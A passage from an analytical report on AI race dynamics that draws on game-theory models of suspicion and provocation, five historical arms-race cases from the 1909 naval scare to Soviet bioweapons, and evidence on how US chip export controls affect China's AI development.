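The two sides disagree about what else OpenAI knew. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Buckmaster alleged the company had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the company's proof. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve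 its models, but thinks this is unlikely. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a question of trust, because researchers who use a leading company's tools need to know that their unpublished discoveries are safe.

The episode shows that a vague and partly mistaken rumour can prompt a leading AI company to start work the same day. It also shows that a rival may need little time, since four days passed between the rumour and the proof, much less than most of the detection lags in the models of pausing. Rivals might finish reacting to a rumour before a government could investigate it.

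But OpenAI says its new model's sudden improvement also inspired the effort, and it might have tried the same problems a few weeks later anyway. The rumour was about what others had achieved, and nobody had promised not to work on mathematics. Joining in also took fewer resources and carried less risk than breaking an arms control agreement. The case is therefore good evidence that news of a rival's progress can speed up an AI company, but weak evidence of how a government would respond to a suspected breach.

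### Who gains from alarm

Some people would like a race to happen. Baliga and Sjöström's 2012 paper *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds such a person to their earlier model of two fearful governments. This provocateur lives in country A, knows its leaders well, and wants A to arm and B not to. All the provocateur can do is make a public statement before the two governments decide whether to arm.

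A provocateur can start an arms race even when everyone knows that is the aim. Suppose a defence official in A who always favours racing gives a speech accusing B of cheating. The official knows the speech will make B more hostile, and so gives it only when A's leaders are wavering and likely to join a race out of fear. The speech is therefore evidence about A, though not about B. B concludes that A is about to race and starts racing itself. A's leaders expect this and do the same, although they would have held back if the official had never existed.

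The official's silence also does harm. B can infer from it that A's leaders aren't wavering, so they must be either tough enough to race anyway or too peaceful for a speech to move them. Wavering leaders would have held back if nobody had provoked them, so ruling them out gives B more reason to fear that A is tough. Both governments then become somewhat more likely to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of government in A and B, including the most hawkish, would be better off without the provocateur, who gains only when A's leaders are wavering.

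The two governments can't easily agree to ignore provocations, because a call for calm is only talk. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 US presidential election partly because he failed to resolve the Iranian hostage crisis.

They also describe how militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked India's parliament in December 2001, while Pakistan's president was trying to suppress militant groups. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. The attack was far more than talk, but the model gives much the same result when provocation takes resources or carries risk for the provoker.

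This kind of manipulation works only where fear makes governments more aggressive, as in a trust dilemma. If fear makes them back down, a provocateur has no influence. The result also depends on the provocateur being well informed, because silence alarms B less if the provocateur might not know what A's leaders are thinking.

People with an interest in a race can also influence their own government directly, by exaggerating its rival's progress. If a halt would stop a company from training its next model, that company gains when officials believe China is about to overtake the United States. So does a military agency whose budget depends on the Chinese threat. Their warnings may still be true, and they may know more about Chinese AI than anyone else in the country. But officials should give their warnings less weight than those of people with nothing to gain.

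Suppose lobbyists spread so many stories that A hears a rumour of cheating in 60% of the cases where B is complying, instead of 30%. By Bayes' rule, a rumour should then raise A's suspicion from 10% to only 13%, and A should keep the agreement. If A doesn't realise how many of the stories come from lobbyists, it will still put its suspicion at 23% and start racing. Even if A does realise, the lobbying does some damage, because A will also disregard rumours that are true.

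### Keeping a rival guessing

B could perhaps end the rumours by opening its laboratories, but it may have an innocent reason not to. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) studies a small power that can refuse inspections that would show whether it has advanced weapons. One example is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought his enemies would be more likely to attack if they were sure it had none. Israel's silence about nuclear weapons may deter enemies without inviting sanctions or a regional arms race.

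In one model, a big power, A, decides whether to attack a small power, B. A may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks B is probably unarmed. Inspections are cheap and never wrong, yet they can make B more likely to arm.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that A is a dove, a 30% chance that it is an opportunist and a 10% chance that it is a hawk. B loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 6 if it is attacked while armed. The weapons cost 1.2. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed B faces a 40% chance of attack, from an opportunist or a hawk, and an expected loss of 4. Only a hawk would attack an armed B, so B will arm and expect to lose 0.6 plus the cost of the weapons, or 1.8 in total.

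Without inspections, A can't see whether B has weapons, so buying them doesn't directly deter anyone. Their only benefit is to save B 4 if A attacks, so they are worth their cost only if the chance of attack is at least 30%. B will then arm some of the time, just often enough that doubt deters a third of the opportunists. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt", a phrase from earlier writing on Iraq.

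Doubt can benefit the big power by slowing the spread of weapons, and in some cases it benefits both sides. But it also sometimes leads opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed. In this example B is worse off with doubt, with an expected loss of 3 compared with 1.8 under inspection.

An armed B may not dare to show its weapons, even though doing so could scare off the opportunists. The model also includes a small chance that B's leaders are "crazy" and would share the weapons with terrorists. If A took the display as a sign of such leaders, it would be more likely to attack. A state with a powerful secret AI system could face a similar choice, since revealing the system might deter a rival or convince it that an attack was urgent.

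If state B is behind in AI, it may likewise refuse inspections to hide its weakness from state A. A's doubt about B's strength protects B from an attack, but under an agreed halt it also lowers A's confidence that B is complying, and A can respond by racing as well as by attacking. How much a refusal lowers that confidence depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose A initially sees a 10% chance that B is cheating, and 90% of cheating states would refuse inspections. If 60% of honest states would also refuse, a refusal should raise A's suspicion only to 14%, and A could still keep an agreement that required 80% confidence in B's compliance. If only 10% of honest states would refuse, a refusal should raise A's suspicion to 50%.

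## Suspected secret work in five earlier arms races

In each of five earlier arms races, one side either suspected its rival of secret work or failed to notice secret work that was under way. Records or witnesses that emerged later show fairly well what the rival was doing. Only the last two cases involve a restriction that rival states had accepted. In the other three, a state had published its own timetable, scientists had stopped publishing, or a government had kept its weapons secret.

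### The British naval scare of 1909

In August 1908, Captain Herbert Heath, Britain's naval attaché in Berlin, asked to visit the Schichau shipyard in Danzig. The Germans refused then and again in early 1909, and Heath concluded that they were hiding a battleship they had started ahead of schedule. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that Heath was right about the early start, but the ship did not enter service early.

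Germany had made Britain no promises about shipbuilding, but its Fleet Laws set out when it would order each ship, and British planners relied on this timetable. They expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts, the newest type of large warship, by spring 1912, when Britain would have 18. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, thought Germany would have 17 and possibly 21 by then if it was secretly building ahead of the timetable.

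British attachés had been reporting since 1905 that German shipyards and the arms manufacturer Krupp were expanding. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence thought Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine battleships a year, while an Admiralty report had put Britain's maximum at six. This caused no panic, because the Admiralty saw no sign that Germany would use the extra capacity. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, later told Parliament that in the winter of 1907–8 there had been "no indication" of any plan to build early (Hansard, 1909).

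In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards had already received two battleship orders that were not due until after 1 April 1909. Heath confirmed the story. In February 1909, Trevor Dawson of the British arms firm Vickers went to Danzig for the Admiralty. The shipyard turned him away, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, a metal used in armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

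Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. McKenna had opposed naval spending when he came to the Admiralty, but he now demanded six, then eight, and was ready to resign over it. The public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually ordered all eight.

At the end of March 1909, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of Germany's naval office, admitted that he had promised two contracts months early. He said he did this to get a better price and still expected the ships 36 months after the official date. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships early, so the British didn't believe him. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the British navy, wrote, "We must have a large margin against lying!" But neither ship was early, and Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. It did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun.

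Some accounts say the arms trade invented the scare. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* blames H. H. Mulliner, a British manufacturer who had been warning the Admiralty about Krupp since 1906, and reports that Winston Churchill later admitted the claims were false. Seligmann finds that the Admiralty had better sources of its own and distrusted Mulliner, who stood to profit from a bigger navy. Dawson's firm also stood to profit, but the Admiralty seems to have trusted him because he was a former naval officer.

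The Admiralty had most of its facts right but wrongly forecast four to eight extra German ships on the basis of two early contracts. It knew that German factories were modern and assumed that they would build quickly, but it knew much less about the German navy's slow purchasing rules or about the armour makers, who had a near-monopoly and often delivered late. The published timetable may have made matters worse, because early contracts would have seemed ordinary without it. Meanwhile, Germans feared an imminent British attack, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

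### Silence in the physics journals

In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists in the United States tried to stop the publication of research on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, through a voluntary pledge. They feared that Germany would use the research to make a bomb. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, that leading American and British physicists agreed, but that Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused. He apparently did so because an American journal had published a letter on the subject. Its author had submitted it before all the Americans had joined the pledge, so it was hardly a breach, but it may have looked like one to Joliot. Most publication continued for about another year.

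In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to censor American journals, and papers on fission soon stopped appearing. *Physical Review* did not print the papers it had held back until 1946, as APS News (2024) recounts.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he came across some recent foreign journals, noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics, and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research and build one too.

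The lack of papers on fission was informative to Flyorov because physicists had published so many before. A review article of January 1940 had cited nearly a hundred from the first year after the discovery of fission. But physicists might also have stopped publishing because they had moved to other war work, such as radar. If Flyorov had thought there was a 20% chance of a Western bomb project, a 90% chance that such a project would silence the journals, and a 20% chance that other war work would do so without one, the silence should have raised his estimate of a bomb project to 53%. He was right to be suspicious, but his government would have needed better evidence before committing scarce resources in the middle of a war.

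The Soviet Union had better evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were starting large projects to build a fission weapon. The reports interested the Kremlin, and the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His letter may have helped, but the Soviet Union would probably have started its project without it.

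Continued publication would also have helped the Soviet Union. In February 1941, before the spies' reports, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* proposed military uses of atomic energy, drawing mostly on papers published abroad. The physicists therefore had to choose between publishing results that rivals could use and stopping, which would reveal that they had something to hide. Rivals ignore silence in Ding's model of safety warnings, but silence is much more conspicuous when a laboratory suddenly stops publishing.

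### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within months it also launched the first two artificial satellites. No agreement limited ICBMs, and the Soviet Union kept the size of its force secret. A CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to an American estimate from the end of 1957 that the Soviet test programme had "an extremely high priority" and might even be a crash effort.

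American analysts later put numbers on the threat, and then had to reduce them sharply. The 1961 figures come from the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which reprints that September's intelligence estimate:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate made in 1959** | 35 | 140–200 | – |
| **Estimate made in September 1961** | – | 10–25 | 75–125 |
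| **US Air Force's dissent in September 1961** | – | about 50 | about 250 |

Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, did much to bring the figure down. The range of 10 to 25 was still an estimate, because the analysts thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where ICBMs were likely to be. The low end of that range allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire only a few missiles.

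The 1959 forecast assumed that a country able to build ICBMs would quickly build many. In 1961, analysts thought Soviet leaders had found their first model too cumbersome and had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few while developing a better one. There was still a Soviet build-up, but only a small part of it was aimed at America. The Soviets had deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

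Some analysts had seen this earlier. In April 1960 an American working group concluded that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, its test range at Tyuratam. British intelligence also made better estimates of the ICBM force, using much the same raw information. The errors in the official estimates therefore came from analysts' assumptions as well as from a lack of evidence. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the official estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it, and puts more weight on the impression Soviet tests and space flights made on everyone. The CIA was defending its own record, but the tests and flights certainly did make a strong impression.

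Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake with propaganda that exaggerated their ICBM force. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This was the deterrence by doubt that Baliga and Sjöström describe, but it also helped prompt an American build-up. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and as president he sped up American missile programmes in early 1961, before the September estimate. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, though it would have built many of them anyway because the programme began before Kennedy took office. But the September estimate already predicted that the growing number of protected American missile sites would influence how many missiles the Soviet Union built next.

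### The nuclear test moratorium

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The agreement to stop was loose and provided for no inspectors, and President Dwight Eisenhower had at first offered only a one-year halt. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that all three countries held last-minute tests in September and October, so the approaching halt led them to carry out some tests sooner.

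American opponents of the moratorium worried that the Soviet Union would test secretly underground, and they worked out elaborate ways a ban could be evaded. New American data seemed to show that underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had thought. The data were misleading, but they made a treaty harder to negotiate. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept asking for permission to resume testing, and Khrushchev's generals asked him for the same.

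The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union openly broke it. At the end of August 1961 it announced that it would test again, and did so on 1 September. In late October it set off two bombs that American officials estimated at about 30 and 50 megatons, the larger more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

A series on this scale needed long preparation. According to an American intelligence estimate of 7 September, in the US State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, but contingency work at the test sites had been under way "for many months". In *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the official Herbert Scoville dates the logistics to the spring and says design work had continued vigorously since 1958. These preparations did not breach the moratorium,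 which covered only explosions.

The same estimate gives two main reasons for the Soviet decision. The armed forces wanted tests, most urgently for missile defences, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong in the Berlin crisis. The analysts did not mention any Soviet fear of American cheating, but they thought Soviet leaders had waited to see whether the United States would resume testing first, which would have let the Soviet Union test without taking the blame.

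The White House (1961) called the announcement "a form of atomic blackmail". On 5 September, Kennedy (1961) ordered underground tests to resume, saying he had "no other choice". They began in mid-September, but the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The three powers together had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years to 1958.

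The Americans saw this breach at once but needed more than six months to answer it fully, unlike the companies in the model of keeping pace with safety work. The delay came partly from Kennedy's reluctance to resume atmospheric tests, but the Soviet Union had also prepared in advance. American officials reviewing the episode worried that even a signed treaty would not stop the Soviets from preparing another series of tests. A state can protect itself by staying ready to resume testing, but its rival may then take that readiness for a plan to cheat.

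### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and possession of such weapons, followed in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Britain's draft had included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both.

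According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had about 65,000 staff and 40 to 50 sites, according to Smithson in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. If ordered to prepare for a major war, its factories could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

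American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The United States suspected this, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989, 17 years after the signing.

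Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders broke the convention because they thought the United States was breaking it too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had all attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the Americans were still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial.

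American agencies had also encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons to mislead its scientists. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception stopped by mid-year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". According to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book and thought it might have led to the huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

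There is also good evidence that the deception did not cause the breach. The heads of Soviet intelligence saw raw reports and, in Zilinskas's view, must have known that the American programme had ended. Their agencies never found a site in the United States where it might be continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former officials and senior scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He also notes that Communist Party documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, though documents written at least 15 years later are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

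Several people in the Soviet Union had other reasons to want the programme. By the late 1960s it was producing so little that some officers thought of closing it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran it, wanted to save it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetics, in which the country had fallen far behind. Colleagues remembered him saying of the party leadership, "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", although the quotation may be apocryphal. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told doubters that the Americans had moved their weapons work to universities and private companies, a claim that was almost impossible to disprove. In this account, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov exaggerated the rival's progress to their own government, as lobbyists with an interest in a race are expected to do.

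Zilinskas counts distrust of Nixon's decision as an important influence, while Leitenberg gives the deception no role in the breach. Both historians may be partly right if suspicion of the United States helped justify a programme that its backers wanted anyway. The documents from 1971 are still secret, so nobody can be sure. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, and they would have given its opponents in Moscow evidence to use against Smirnov's story.

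Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the breach with the Soviet government as many as 15 times, but the United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme. It had given up these weapons partly because it saw little military use for them, and it still had its nuclear arsenal. It stood to lose little by holding back alone, so it needed little confidence in Soviet compliance.

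### False alarms, true alarms and missed breaches

The cases differ in how the suspicion compared with the facts, and in how long the truth took to come out:

| Case | Kind of case | Time until the rival learned the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **German battleships** | False alarm, based on real early contracts | About three years |
| **Soviet ICBMs** | False alarm about numbers | About four years |
| **Western fission research** | True alarm | Within about a year of Flyorov's letter, at most |
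| **Soviet nuclear tests** | Open breach after quiet preparation | At once for the tests, months for the preparation |
| **Soviet biological weapons** | Missed breach | 17 years after signing |

The biological case may also contain a false alarm, to the extent that anyone in Moscow believed the stories about the United States.

In both of the main false alarms, officials correctly judged that the rival could build quickly, then assumed that it would. Better information about factories made the first false alarm worse, because it raised the estimate of what Germany could build without showing what it was building. The missed breach involved work that looks harmless from outside and a treaty that gave nobody the right to inspect the sites. AI development is more like biological research than shipbuilding in this respect, because it can also look harmless from outside.

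These five cases can't show how often suspicion leads to an arms race. Historians study them because something went badly wrong or nearly did, and they seldom write books about rumours that officials checked and dismissed. Four of the five also involve the Soviet Union, and a less secretive state might have caused fewer alarms and hidden fewer breaches.

The cases also offer little support for the story of the mountain data centre, in which a false rumour destroys an agreement that both sides were keeping. The moratorium ended because Soviet leaders wanted to test, and the best evidence on biological weapons points to domestic motives. The closest match is Joliot's refusal to join the pledge on fission research, but that was a dispute among scientists about a single letter. The cases are better evidence that secrecy can lead a rival to overestimate a programme and arm against it, and that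 a state can hide a very large breach for many years.

A later restriction on nuclear testing did hold after the moratorium collapsed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need, so they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers. A breach would have been hard to hide. In 1958, experts from both sides had judged that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, but only 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

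The treaty also gave the signatories much less reason to cheat, because they could still test underground. America's military chiefs accepted it on conditions that included continued testing and better monitoring. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but underground tests became routine and the superpowers kept developing new weapons.

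## Whether export controls speed up China's AI effort

Unlike a test ban, US controls on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools don't depend on China's consent. They could make China try harder to develop AI while leaving it with less compute, and each effect needs its own evidence.

### The controls since 2022

Before 2022, the United States mostly restricted individual Chinese companies by putting them on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that can receive certain American goods only under licence. In 2019 it added Huawei, which makes phones, network equipment and chips. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole. It tightened the rules in November 2023 (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, *Throwing sand in the chips*, 2026) and again in December 2024.

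The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 limiting access to AI chips worldwide. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. An older requirement still covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had to remind exporters of it in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

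Meanwhile, BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a seller may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

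BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). It is unclear how many arrived, because the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

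The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, although US companies with data centres there are exempt, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Without special approval, a data centre or linked group of them can serve Chinese companies only if its processing power is no more than that of about 570 chips at the performance ceiling BIS set in January, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule is unlikely to have had much effect yet.

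### Less compute and more effort

With less compute, Chinese developers must train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. But scarcity also makes substitutes more valuable. A Chinese chipmaker that couldn't otherwise compete with Nvidia gains customers who can't buy Nvidia's chips. Companies stockpile chips before the next rule takes effect, and engineers work harder to get results from weaker ones. Buyers of banned chips also have a reason to hide where they got them.

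Which effect is larger may depend on how far ahead one looks. Suppose that without controls China would obtain 100 units of compute this year, 95 imported and 5 made at home, and that both amounts would grow by 50% a year. Controls cut this year's imports to 30 units, which still grow by 50% a year, but raise the growth of home production to 100% a year. China's supply this year falls to 35 units, and its annual supply takes about nine years to exceed what it would have been without controls. It would take a little over four years if China had started with 20 of the 100 units made at home, and 17 years if it had started with 5 but the controls had raised the growth of home production only to 75%.

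To estimate the net effect of export controls, an analyst would need to know how much compute Chinese developers get from licensed imports, smuggling, foreign data centres and Chinese factories. The analyst would also need to estimate how much they would have had without controls, which is even harder. China launched its national chip fund and its Made in China 2025 plan years before the October 2022 controls, so some of its progress would have happened anyway. Scarcity also doesn't explain every gain in efficiency, because American companies want to save compute too.

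### What controls did to Chinese companies' research

The strongest evidence that controls stimulate research comes from an older American rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the 2007 restrictions on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped ones.

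The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Its spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1% relative to the second group, and its patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their applications for related patents.

These are large effects, and the 18 dropped products make a better comparison than most studies of sanctions have. But BIS considered products' military value and whether other countries sold them when choosing which to drop, so the firms that bought the dropped products may have differed from the rest. The products were also mostly far simpler than today's AI chips, and a firm that applies for a patent may still be far from having a working factory.

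*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese firms added to the US Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with similar firms that were not. The listed firms' patents fell by 9.9%, or 14.0% when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents than before. Patents also rose modestly among firms in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones.

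The two results may be compatible. A firm that loses a component can try to make it or pay a supplier to do so, but losing research partners also takes away some of the knowledge needed to make it. Firms in advanced chipmaking probably face both losses. There is some evidence that the flow of knowledge has shrunk. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that US patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the fields affected by American restrictions, compared with other fields.

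Some reports of higher research effort could partly reflect the practice of measuring R&D as a share of assets. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no significant change in listed firms' R&D spending in data from 2015 to 2022. The firms' total assets fell, so R&D rose as a share of assets without any increase in research. Firms that could still hope for licences built up their inventories, while those under stricter rules received more government subsidies. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found higher R&D input and more patents among companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022, so the disagreement is not settled.

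Huawei's R&D spending grew more slowly after the US added the company to its Entity List in 2019. Spending rose 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, then about 12% a year from 2018 to 2022, when it went from 101.5 billion to 161.5 billion yuan. Without the earlier growth rate, that increase is easy to misread as defiance.

All these studies concern older rules or company listings, and none measures what the 2022 chip controls did to Chinese AI. They suggest that controls can increase research under some conditions, but even then China might have much less compute than it would have bought without the controls.

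### Chips made, bought and smuggled

Trade records give a more direct view of the recent controls. Bonnet and colleagues examined monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 and estimated that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21% and raised other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. Equipment exports from the European Union more than doubled. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, so Chinese buyers may have been stocking up while they could. The equipment will increase China's capacity to make chips, though Bonnet and colleagues think long-planned industrial policy probably contributed to the growth in Chinese production.

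China's output of AI chips still appears small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's tripled, for example, Huawei's would rise by half.

Such estimates are also rough. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that production was probably about 100 times as large (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Multiplying the two figures puts Chinese output at about 0.25% of American output, far below the 4% for Huawei alone. The estimates cover different years and chips, but that probably doesn't explain all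 of the sixteenfold gap.

The main obstacle to better Chinese chips is the lack of a machine that prints very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially, and export restrictions prevent China from buying them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese programme had built a prototype in Shenzhen with help from former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The prototype could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

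This is the clearest example of a control encouraging both substitution and secrecy, but it is weak evidence against the 2022 rules. During Trump's first term, the United States had already persuaded the Netherlands to withhold EUV machines, and a government that wanted its own chip industry might have tried to copy the machines anyway. A prototype can also be many years away from reliable mass production.

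Smuggling is harder to measure, because successful smugglers leave no record. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the servers cost $40,000 for each AI chip inside, they held about 62,000 chips, or 7% of the number BIS approved for legal export in six months. This one case isn't enough to estimate the total amount of smuggling.

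Investigations are also slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating possible chip diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and the case was still open in November 2026. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Some Chinese companies had legal access to restricted chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the rules did not prevent at the time.

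Chinese engineers have also made good use of weaker chips. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) cite Tencent, which powered its Hunyuan-Large model with Nvidia's H20, a chip the controls then allowed. They argue that using software to get more out of such chips had eroded the American advantage.

Chinese models remain fairly close to American ones despite the shortage of chips. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026, and a letter from US senators in November cited estimates of six to nine months. Both are close to Epoch AI's estimate that the lead has averaged seven months since 2023. A steady gap could mean that the controls achieved little, or that China would have caught up without them.

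The gap also reflects copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than making the same discoveries independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. A country short of chips could stay close behind this way but still be unable to take the lead.

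### The dispute over backfiring

Anthropic argues that efficiency can't replace compute, because researchers need compute to discover efficient methods. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, and its advantage should grow as AI does more of the research. The company also cites Chinese executives who say a shortage of chips is a main constraint. One of them dismissed the idea that American imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If that executive is right, selling chips to China would add to its compute without weakening the Chinese chip industry much. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

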